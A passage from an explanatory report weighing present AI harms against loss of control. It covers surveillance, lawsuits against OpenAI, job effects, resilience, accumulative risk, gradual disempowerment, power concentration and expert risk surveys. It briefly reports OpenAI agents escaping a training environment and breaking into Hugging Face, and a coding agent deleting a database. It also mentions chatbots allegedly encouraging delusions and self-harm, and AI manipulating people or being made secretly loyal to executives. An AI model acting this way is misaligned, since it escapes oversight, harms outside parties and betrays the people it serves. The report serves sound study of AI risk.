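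Secrecy can leave the people an AI system affects without reasons for its decisions. In El Periódico's *La IA predictiva es una vía rápida hacia el totalitarismo* (2026), Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz discusses systems that help decide which migrants may enter a country and who receives public aid. She says an algorithm can reject people without anyone knowing why, which she considers contrary to the most important values of liberal democracy. If she is right, an unexplained rejection wrongs a person even when it is accurate.

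Surveillance is especially hard to refuse. In a TechCrunch interview quoted in Thought Shrapnel's *AI = surveillance*, Signal president Meredith Whittaker describes someone walking past a facial recognition camera whose emotion-guessing software may record, rightly or wrongly, that they are sad or a liar. She says companies market such systems to employers, governments and border agencies, which use the results to decide what people can have and do. Signal uses a small AI model to find faces in users' photographs so that they can blur them before posting. Because that model runs entirely on the user's device, the same kind of technology can protect privacy when the user controls it.

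These accounts explain how people lose the chance to refuse or appeal, but they don't measure how often it happens. Reid's week in jail is one documented case. Calculating a rate would require police forces and agencies to publish how often they use such systems and how often the results are wrong.

Chatbots can harm the people who choose to use them. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private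 suits.

The claims in the suits are allegations, and causation may be hard to prove. Someone who harms himself after talking to a chatbot might have done so anyway, and the company holds many of the records that could help settle this. But the suits are evidence against the bleakest version of the loop, because they show that states are still willing to take one of the most powerful AI companies to court.

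### Jobs lost and jobs exposed

The case often includes AI's effect on work. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) reports a Stanford study of employment since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16% relative to other workers, while employment among older workers and in unexposed occupations did not change. Employers could produce this gap by hiring fewer graduates, so it doesn't mean that 16% of the young workers lost their jobs. Other researchers dispute how much of the decline AI caused.

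Freelancers may have felt the effect sooner. Hazra and colleagues cite research that found weekly job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for manual work after ChatGPT appeared. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after AI image generators arrived. A drop in posts doesn't necessarily mean an equal loss of jobs, since some clients may have hired someone they already knew, but these figures measure something that has already happened.

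Tawil describes an influential estimate of workers' exposure to AI, which found that GPT-4, together with software people were likely to build around it, could speed up at least half the tasks of more than 46% of workers. He treats this kind of figure as an upper bound on what AI could automate. A worker who does half her tasks faster might lose her job or might do more work for the same pay, and tests of AI's abilities don't show which will happen. In March 2026, expert judges rated an OpenAI model's work as good as or better than a professional's on 83% of a set of office tasks. That same month, the best system on a test built from multi-day freelance projects completed about 4% of them to a professional standard. Models have improved since, but the gap between those results shows how much measured performance depends on the choice of tasks.

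It is also unclear how much of the damage to jobs is due to control asymmetry. Tawil gives the example of four self-checkout kiosks and one supervisor replacing four cashiers. The cashiers would be out of work even if a hundred companies sold kiosks and published every detail of how they worked. Concentration matters more to who benefits from the automation. Hazra and colleagues argue that when a few firms own the technology, the gains go mostly to people who own capital, and workers lose bargaining power. Workers can start losing that power before anyone is fired. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a software engineer dreads his colleagues asking, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" He still has his job, but his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority.

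### Why not deal with it later?

Putting control asymmetry before loss of control also requires a reason to think that loss of control can wait. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that governments can wait to act on extinction because they would see it coming. The paper responds to the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and its first concern is suffering "of the sort that we know is possible". AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without people only if somebody automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people would have a chance to intervene at every stage. Meanwhile, researchers have documented present harms and proposed solutions.

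This argument is strongest against an AI that kills everyone and then has to keep itself running, and weaker against one that leaves people alive and uses them. Richards and colleagues anticipate that a system might manipulate people into helping it, and recommend teaching the public to recognize AI manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. This would also help against today's scammers. But a checkpoint is useful only if someone monitors it, and OpenAI learned of its agents' July 2026 break-in only from the firm they had hacked.

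Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a different argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but object to moral calculations in which a large enough catastrophe outweighs everything else. They argue from rights that if someone is entitled to a fair decision, a benefit to other people doesn't cancel the wrong of denying it.

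Some of their remedies are already practical. AlgorithmWatch develops methods, with input from a wide range of people, for assessing how an AI system might affect fundamental rights. It also examined companies' chatbot safeguards against misinformation during elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that they did not reliably recognize and protect regional candidates. Outsiders could find this fault without building their own model, which is some evidence that they can scrutinize AI companies despite having fewer resources.

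Zuboff goes much further, arguing that governments should abolish the business practices she describes, as they abolished child labor, and that Europe still has an opportunity to act. Her best argument for urgency is that the surrender of public information to these companies is a "meta-crisis" that "obstructs solutions to all other crises" (Zuboff, 2022, *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*). If that is true, even someone who fears runaway AI most should want to curb the companies first, since a government that cannot regulate their use of personal data is unlikely to regulate a superintelligence they have built.

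### El Louadi's table

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes the most systematic attempt to turn this case into a ranking. It divides AI risks into observable and speculative ones, and considers the evidence for each risk, how near it is, and how much anyone can do about it (its tractability).

| Risk | Evidence | Proximity | Tractability | Current impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | | | | |
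| Displacement of workers | Documented | Immediate | High | More than 300 million jobs at risk |
| Amplified bias | Measured | Immediate | Medium | "Epistemic degradation" in 95% of generative AI deployments |
| Concentrated power | Quantified | Ongoing | Low | Four firms control 90% of computing power |
| **Speculative** | | | | |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Hypothetical | 5–10 years or more | Near zero | None observed |
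| Recursive self-improvement | Unobserved | Unknown | Currently intractable | None observed |

El Louadi concludes that governments should deal with the observable risks first, and regards talk of extinction as an ideological distraction from them.

The table is useful because it makes the criteria explicit, but several of its entries are flawed. The 300 million jobs are exposed jobs, so they don't belong in a column for current impact. El Louadi doesn't explain what counts as "epistemic degradation". The figure for computing power is well above Epoch AI's estimate that five companies hold 71%, although computing power is concentrated in a few companies, as the table suggests.

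Concentrated power also does badly by El Louadi's own criteria. Its tractability is low, which weakens the argument for putting it first on the grounds that remedies exist. Audits and rights of appeal might relieve some of its effects, but they would not change who holds the computing power. The near-zero score for misalignment is debatable too. Elsewhere, El Louadi counts the alignment problems of existing models as observable and highly tractable, and work on those problems may help with later models.

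More importantly, the table has no column for how much harm a risk could do, or for whether anyone could reverse that harm. The scale and irreversibility of the possible harm are the main reasons for putting loss of control first. The table can show which risks have the best evidence, but someone who cares about the size of a catastrophe has no reason to accept it as a ranking.

The entry on self-improvement is also out of date. El Louadi argued in November 2025 that people had made every major advance in AI design and controlled all the resources that progress depended on. El Louadi's evidence of diminishing returns was that annual research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains were bound to shrink as models approached that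 limit.

Tawil reports that by the spring of 2026, top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have automated almost all of their coding. METR later found that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration in AI capabilities at Anthropic. People still direct the research, so nobody has observed the fully independent self-improvement that El Louadi meant, but AI now plays a large part in improving AI. El Louadi acknowledged that the data through 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration, and the paper's emphasis on evidence is a reason to revise the entry.

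### From a gap to a breakdown

A few organizations certainly have far more control over AI than everyone else, but the claim that this will cause a systemic breakdown is a forecast. Loi and colleagues suggest one way it could happen, in which violations of human rights erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then cannot deal with threats to its existence. They consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilization as misaligned AI.

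Like the argument for an AI takeover, this chain is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. Governments can violate some people's rights for decades and still hold competitive elections, as the United States did under segregation. Undemocratic states can also coordinate against catastrophe. The Soviet Union signed several nuclear arms treaties with the United States. Zuboff's claim about a meta-crisis would be easier to test. If she is right, places that restrain technology companies should get better at solving their other problems. Europe has stricter privacy law than the United States, so the two can be roughly compared. Surveys of how likely experts think AI is to centralize power can't substitute for that kind of evidence.

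Defenders of the case can drop the forecast and keep most of their policies. The bookkeeper should be able to learn why a program rejected her whether or not democracy is in danger, and a facial recognition match shouldn't be enough to put a man in jail. Tawil makes a similar argument about employment. Nobody knows whether AI will destroy jobs quickly, change them slowly or create more than it eliminates. Governments can still collect better data and run trials of job training and wage insurance, which replaces part of the income displaced workers lose when they have to take lower-paid jobs.

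This is a good reply to the claim that present-day remedies must wait for proof of a coming collapse. It is less persuasive as a reason to put them first, because a policy can be worthwhile and still be less urgent than another. Loi and colleagues would object that violations of basic rights don't belong in such a comparison. But a government with too few inspectors and judges has to decide which violations to pursue first, and the people an AI takeover would kill or subjugate have rights too.

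## Two positions that refuse to rank the risks

Some writers reject the assumption in both cases that governments must decide which risk comes first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to build defenses that are worth having whatever AI turns out to do. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and others think that present harms and the feared catastrophe may be earlier and later stages of one process.

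### Defenses worth having either way

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this takes neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because someone must turn each new method into a product and organizations must then change how they work. They offer this as their median forecast and put no probabilities on it.

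In their October 2026 essay on the AI safety movement, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI an amplifier of existing systemic risks. A criminal who uses AI to write malicious code, for example, may still get into a hospital's network through software that nobody has updated. Narayanan and Kapoor think the people who warn of extinction are wrong about superintelligence but right that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and their evidence for the second point doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

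Pandemics are their clearest example. The 2019 report that warned of a pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people also estimated that it would destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, or at most $16 billion a year for eight billion people. Five percent of a $100 trillion economy is $5 trillion, so the spending would pay for itself if it prevented one such pandemic about every 300 years, even without counting the deaths. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements, most of which governments never made. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation.

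They think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because its specialists rarely model catastrophes at all. Companies keep the losses from everyday attacks manageable, but an attack that spread across the internet could cost more than insurers can pay. By 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's already excluded severe state-backed attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience, which they define in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The early internet shows how this can work. Worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with safer browsers, faster repairs and rewards for anyone who reported a flaw. They also adopted automated tools that find flaws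 on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use the same tools, but defenders knew their own systems better. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, which often have nobody to defend them.

Biological attacks offer more places to intervene. AI may help an attacker find information, but the attacker still needs materials, specialized equipment and skills that are hard to learn from text. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic biology products, and governments can track dangerous materials. Both measures would also work against an attacker who didn't use AI.

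The July 2026 hacking episode gives this approach some support. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) identifies the outside firm as Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software. OpenAI learned of the break-in from the victim, so the defender had detected something the developer had missed.

### Could resilience come too late?

Resilience helps a society recover from harm, so it works only if the society survives and has time to respond. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but the backup is little use if the attacker still controls the network and can erase the records again. A very fast loss of control over AI might leave no time to respond, and society could not, by definition, recover from a permanent one.

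Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this forecast. They reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI quickly leaps far beyond human ability, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They also argue that the main alternative, keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, protects less than it seems to. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the core techniques for building AI are public and rivals can match the best systems within months. Governments would have to keep tightening their restrictions, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still make them ineffective, leaving a society that had relied on them with no other defense. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access may give defenders some time.

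The AI Futures Project disputes the forecast in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues against six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI without aligning it. METR later found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which supports the project's case against strict speed limits. The finding doesn't show that the whole economy will change quickly, and even *AI is not normal technology*, another critical reply, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the job market in 2035. But a runaway system would not have to wait for the economy to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about human attackers, who can do harm without slowly changing an organization first.

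Their argument about restrictions also concerns a different danger, that of criminals and hostile states getting hold of released AI. OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment inside the company, so rivals soon catching up doesn't show that rules on how companies train and contain their systems would be useless.

Resilience would therefore help whichever forecast is right, but it would be enough only if AI left people time to respond. Resilience also takes time to build. *Radical Optionality* assumes that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that governments need years to build the institutions to handle it. That is a reason to begin now, but the record on pandemics suggests that governments may not. In slides that share the title of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have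 work to do but we're on track." The October essay's judgment that governments are drastically underinvesting fits the evidence better.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rank the risks more than they appear to. They refuse to join either side, but they would spend first on dangers with well-understood causes, and they don't think an AI takeover is one of those dangers.

### Many small harms and one collapse

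The October essay also mentions harm that builds up slowly, which Narayanan and Kapoor call accumulative risk, a concept they credit to Kasirzadeh. For example, chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, which speeds up the decline of journalism.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. In an accumulative catastrophe, many less severe disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The two types differ in how the harm spreads, what AI is connected to and how the effects reinforce themselves.

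| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | One system sets off a rapid worldwide cascade | Local harms add up and make one another worse |
| **Connection** | The system can reach all critical infrastructure | Only some critical infrastructure relies on AI |
| **Feedback** | The system keeps strengthening its own position | Damage to politics, security and the economy runs in every direction |

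She illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2035:

1. People can no longer tell faked videos from real ones, and constant surveillance makes them afraid to speak freely. They stop trusting the press and the government.
2. Criminals use AI to take over badly protected household devices and launch larger and larger attacks with them.
3. Automated trading and deceptive financial products make markets fragile.
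4. A cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents.
5. Markets crash and riots break out. Disinformation that was spreading before the blackout has already divided people, which makes order harder to restore.
6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilization may never recover.

A healthier society could survive the fourth step, the blackout. Most of Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, and nearly everyone had it back by the next morning. People mostly believed what the authorities told them, banks stayed solvent, and neighboring countries supplied electricity. The blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario is so destructive because the first three steps have removed these advantages.

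However, Kasirzadeh's blackout is also far bigger than the Spanish one. An attack that cut power to three continents would be a disaster even for a society with excellent newspapers and sound banks, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the earlier decline. She explains the last step of her argument least. She acknowledges that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is much more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, a local crisis that quickly became global. Most economies recovered from it, though, so the pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread everywhere but not that it would be irreversible.

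### When institutions no longer need people

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a sudden collapse, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that might not include one. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these institutions can't function without people's work. In the United States about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumers, who get most of their money by working, account for about 70% of spending.

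Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to provide schools and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. If AI did all this work, governments would have less reason to provide schools and rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

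This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved does what its owner wants. A company whose managers insist on approving each decision may lose business to a faster competitor that lets AI decide. Chin and colleagues similarly describe humanity's loss of control as an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. Unlike a company, whose managers can notice that they have delegated too much, humanity has no central authority to do so.

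The process would begin as control asymmetry. The bookkeeper cannot contest her rejection, but the vendor's managers still decide how the program works. If competition later pushes those managers to leave their own decisions to AI, they lose control too. Humanity could then lose control in the broad sense even if no system escaped or resisted shutdown.

Some obvious remedies would replace one problem with another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay prosperous but lose their influence, and "absolute disempowerment" for cases where people can't secure even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic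 AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar path from widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people who can't afford to live. Since no single faulty system causes this harm, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and from meeting people's needs.

Governments probably do not serve people only to the extent that they need them. Many spend heavily on pensioners, who have stopped working, although pensioners do vote. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it already had strong institutions when companies found the oil in 1969. Courts and elections that are strong before AI revenue arrives may likewise hold up better than ones people try to build afterward.

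### A seizure of power by people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that nobody intends, whereas Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, deals with people who would take power on purpose. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address the world's biggest problems, ranks an AI takeover first. It also places extreme concentration of power through AI among the most pressing problems, meaning that a handful of people would make all the important decisions about the future. Nobody is close to that today. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%.

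Hadshar starts from the fact that large projects have always needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Such workers can quit, leak secrets or refuse to help, but a small group with a large AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone.

This could make a coup much easier. A government might train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. A company might secretly make the AI systems it sells to the army loyal to its own executives, or a foreign power might hack many military systems at once. Hadshar also describes slower routes. The first company to automate AI research might pull so far ahead that it became richer than everyone else combined. Meanwhile, the public might rely on AI advisers that favor the companies that made them. These routes could reinforce one another, because money buys political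 influence and a misinformed public is less likely to object.

Much of what would let a misaligned AI system take power would also let people seize power with an obedient one. Such a seizure would be the most extreme form of control asymmetry, not loss of control in the narrow sense, because the AI would be following orders. If it were permanent, it would be an existential risk, and the main reasons for putting loss of control first, scale and irreversibility, would apply to control asymmetry too.

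Hadshar also argues that the problem is neglected. In September 2025 only a few dozen people were working on it, and the one public grant program she knew of was worth $4 million. But she accepts that power might stay distributed, because AI may turn out to be less powerful than she fears, competitors may catch up, and most people who are powerful now have good reason to resist a newcomer. Although she ranks the problem highly, she advises most readers to keep it in mind for now and not to work on it directly, partly because publicizing ways to seize power could prompt someone to try them.

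### Would the loss be permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and never again having a realistic way to regain it. The paper scores people's influence at a given time from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and separately measures how likely the loss is to be permanent. South Koreans had little influence under military rule, but they regained it in the late 1980s. A few companies' large share of the world's AI computing power is evidence about whether people lose influence, not about whether they could regain it.

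Hadshar gives reasons why people might never recover their influence. Strikes would achieve nothing if machines did all the work, and an uprising couldn't defeat an automated army. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to overthrow it.

All but the last of these reasons assume AI that can replace nearly all workers, soldiers or officials. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely because AI won't become that capable should therefore doubt permanent tyranny for the same reason. But Hadshar's argument relies on people who want to rule others, and such people already exist. It doesn't need AI to develop dangerous goals of its own, which is the part of the takeover argument that Thorstad criticizes most effectively.

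Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe societies sliding toward disaster with little resistance. Their scenarios contain feedback that worsens the decline but hardly any that slows it. But people respond to what they think is happening by voting, organizing and refusing to cooperate.

A toy calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a society starts with R₀ units of resilience, loses *d* units a year to damage from AI and repairs *r* units a year. After *t* years it has:

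R(t) = R₀ − (d − r)t

It collapses if it suffers a shock larger than R(t). Suppose it starts with R = 100 and loses 5 units a year. Without repair, it can survive a shock of 60 in year 8 but not in year 9. If people repair 3 units a year, it can survive that shock through year 20, and if they repair 5, it can survive it indefinitely.

Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out repair will be too gloomy. Kasirzadeh gives repair some attention, asking how anyone could tell when it was no longer enough. Kulveit and colleagues would add that the ability to repair may shrink, for instance if companies' lobbying makes governments less responsive.

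So far, people are at least trying to resist. Texas Public Radio reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and other AI companies called for a slowdown. Calling for a slowdown does not guarantee one, though, and resistance can also do damage. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause serious conflict before the AI exists.

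### Choosing among linked harms

If today's harms can build up to extinction, supporters of almost any cause can claim that extinction is at stake. Hazra and colleagues use accumulative risk to argue that AI safety should give more attention to the future of work. They suggest that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could polarize society and eventually lead to catastrophe. Someone else could start with wrongful arrests, which make people distrust the police, or with falling traffic to news sites. All these chains lead to the same catastrophe, so a government with a limited budget can't use it to choose between them.

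Some people who worry about extinction object to combining the problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and need different names. The two problems could still share a cause, but that wouldn't make them equally urgent.

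Kasirzadeh proposes a "risk contribution checklist" that developers would use to see how their work might add to existential risk, though she doesn't claim that every AI project has a direct link to it. To set priorities, they would also need to know how much each harm contributes and how long its effects last. Suppose two harms each remove 2 units of resilience a year, but society recovers each year's loss from the first within a year and never recovers the losses from the second. After ten years, resilience is down 2 units from the first harm and 20 from the second.

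Used this way, the theory would help governments choose, but some opponents of present-day harm might dislike the results. Damage to courts and elections would rank high because people need both to repair other harms. Randal Quran Reid's week in jail would probably rank low because one wrongful arrest adds little to the risk of civilizational collapse. Those who argue from rights would reply that the arrest matters because it wronged him, regardless of its consequences.

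Kasirzadeh (2025) has since given more practical advice. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, she recommends keeping unlikely catastrophes in view while giving prominence to risks that people can already measure and reduce. She and a colleague reviewed 383 papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested specific ways to reduce a risk. The review shows that researchers have plenty of useful work to do on ordinary failures, but the number of papers on a risk does not indicate how dangerous it is. Her advice is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's and, like theirs, gives some risks priority over others.

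### What evidence of accumulation would look like

Showing that harms are accumulating would take measurements repeated over years, because a single harm, however well documented, isn't enough. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares that go to labor and capital, along with the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. For culture, they would measure how much popular content people still create. For politics, they would track whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand and whether elections still influence what governments do. They would also track AI's role in lobbying, where economic power turns into political power.

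Familiar economic statistics could mislead. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI. This is good evidence that mass replacement of workers had not begun. But in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. So both they and their critics would expect pay to rise early on.

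Researchers can also look for disempowerment in how individuals use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does this for real-world chatbot use, and distinguishes the disempowerment of a person in a particular situation from the more permanent and widespread kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It suggests that the first could lead to the second if people working with AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well, because more and more important work could then drift away from those values. Records of chatbot use could show the start of such a drift, but not whether whole institutions had drifted too.

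The decline might also be too gradual for anyone to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people could give up authority over military systems before they detect the change, and suggests monitoring such systems over long periods. For example, an army could record how often its officers overrule an AI system's recommendations, and occasionally insert a bad one as a test. If officers caught fewer of the bad recommendations each year, they would be losing control even though they still signed every order.

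The most direct test would measure recovery, because Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that AI makes societies less able to recover from shocks. Researchers could compare recovery times after blackouts, bank failures and disputed elections in places that rely heavily on AI and in similar places that use it less. If recovery slowed as AI use grew, and other causes such as poverty or war didn't explain the difference, that would be evidence of accumulation. If recovery stayed as fast or sped up, the hypothesis would be much harder to defend.

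## How likely experts think each risk is, and how far their numbers can be trusted

Measurements like these would take years to collect, so a government that wants a probability now has to ask people for their estimates. Researchers have asked forecasters, AI scientists and specialists in AI risk, and individual estimates for the worst outcomes range from far below 1% to 95%. Some of that range is real disagreement, and some comes from asking different people different questions.

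### A panel that rated both risks

Most well-known surveys cover extinction but not concentrated power, so they can't be used to compare the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison, based on a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

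For each risk, the experts considered the next five years and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who expected serious harm but doubted a catastrophe would happen might put 50 points on "severe" and 5 on "catastrophic". The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts, which the researchers deliberately did not specify. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe for five of the risks.

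| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

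"Power centralization" is close to control asymmetry, and "misalignment" is the nearest category to loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" is broader than either because it covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. Quoting its 21.5% as the chance of losing control of AI would therefore be a mistake.

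The figures for the two nearest categories, about 17% and 18%, are practically equal, given that the 95% confidence interval for power centralization alone runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. These estimates weaken the usual contrast between an improbable catastrophe and a certain harm, because the panel thought a catastrophe from misalignment was far from negligible and one from power centralization was far from certain.

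Mitigations lowered the misalignment figure by about eight points and the power figure by seven. One panelist thought power centralization would be hard to reduce because the companies developing AI are often best placed to profit from it. But the difference between seven and eight points is too small to support that view, and the experts may have imagined different policies.

The panel also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. People who are subject to AI decisions without using the systems themselves, as the bookkeeper was, typically scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability but only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk. The companies that supply computing power and data were the least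 vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because those who could prevent the harm would suffer little of it. Airline passengers likewise die when engineers make mistakes, but safety standards and liability law make carelessness expensive for aircraft manufacturers, while AI has few such rules so far.

### How bad is "catastrophic"?

On the panel's scale, a catastrophe is an event that causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and $100 billion is 0.1% of a $100 trillion world economy. The category therefore includes both human extinction and a wave of cybercrime that causes more than $100 billion in losses.

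The thresholds also aren't equivalent. Treating a $100 billion loss as equal to a million deaths values a life at $100,000. The scale also counts "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts gave power centralization an average probability of 18%, but some may have been thinking of permanent tyranny and others of a large financial loss.

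The experts' comments show that they imagined different scenarios. On misalignment, one expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do engineering jobs that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and could therefore carry out sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems to pursue slightly wrong goals and do smaller amounts of damage. A third gave the example of a programming agent that deletes part of a company's database while doing its task. "Acts against its designers' intentions" is a usable definition of misalignment, so Breakthrough Journal goes too far in calling the concept incoherent. But it objects that people apply the term both to an AI that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks a rule against hacking, which helps explain why people asked about misalignment may not be estimating the same thing.

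The percentages are also averages of the experts' beliefs. If half the panel said 2% and the other half said 34%, the average would be 18%, even though no expert believed that figure. The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is, and they were especially divided on risks including misalignment and power centralization.

Experts rated only the risks in their own fields. On the panel, 125 people claimed expertise in misalignment and 80 in power centralization. Someone who has studied a danger for years knows more about it, but may have chosen to study it because it already seemed serious. The researchers also asked the whole panel to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization and dangerous capabilities remained close in this vote, with 23.5% of the panel including the first among their three and 21.6% the second.

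Adding up the risks would be misleading. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between countries could make several other risks worse. The panel did not estimate a combined probability.

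### Estimates of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

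Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" in the tournament meant a world population below 5,000. Few disasters would kill that many people. The median forecasts for AI killing at least 10% of humanity were higher, at 12% for experts and about 2% for superforecasters. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

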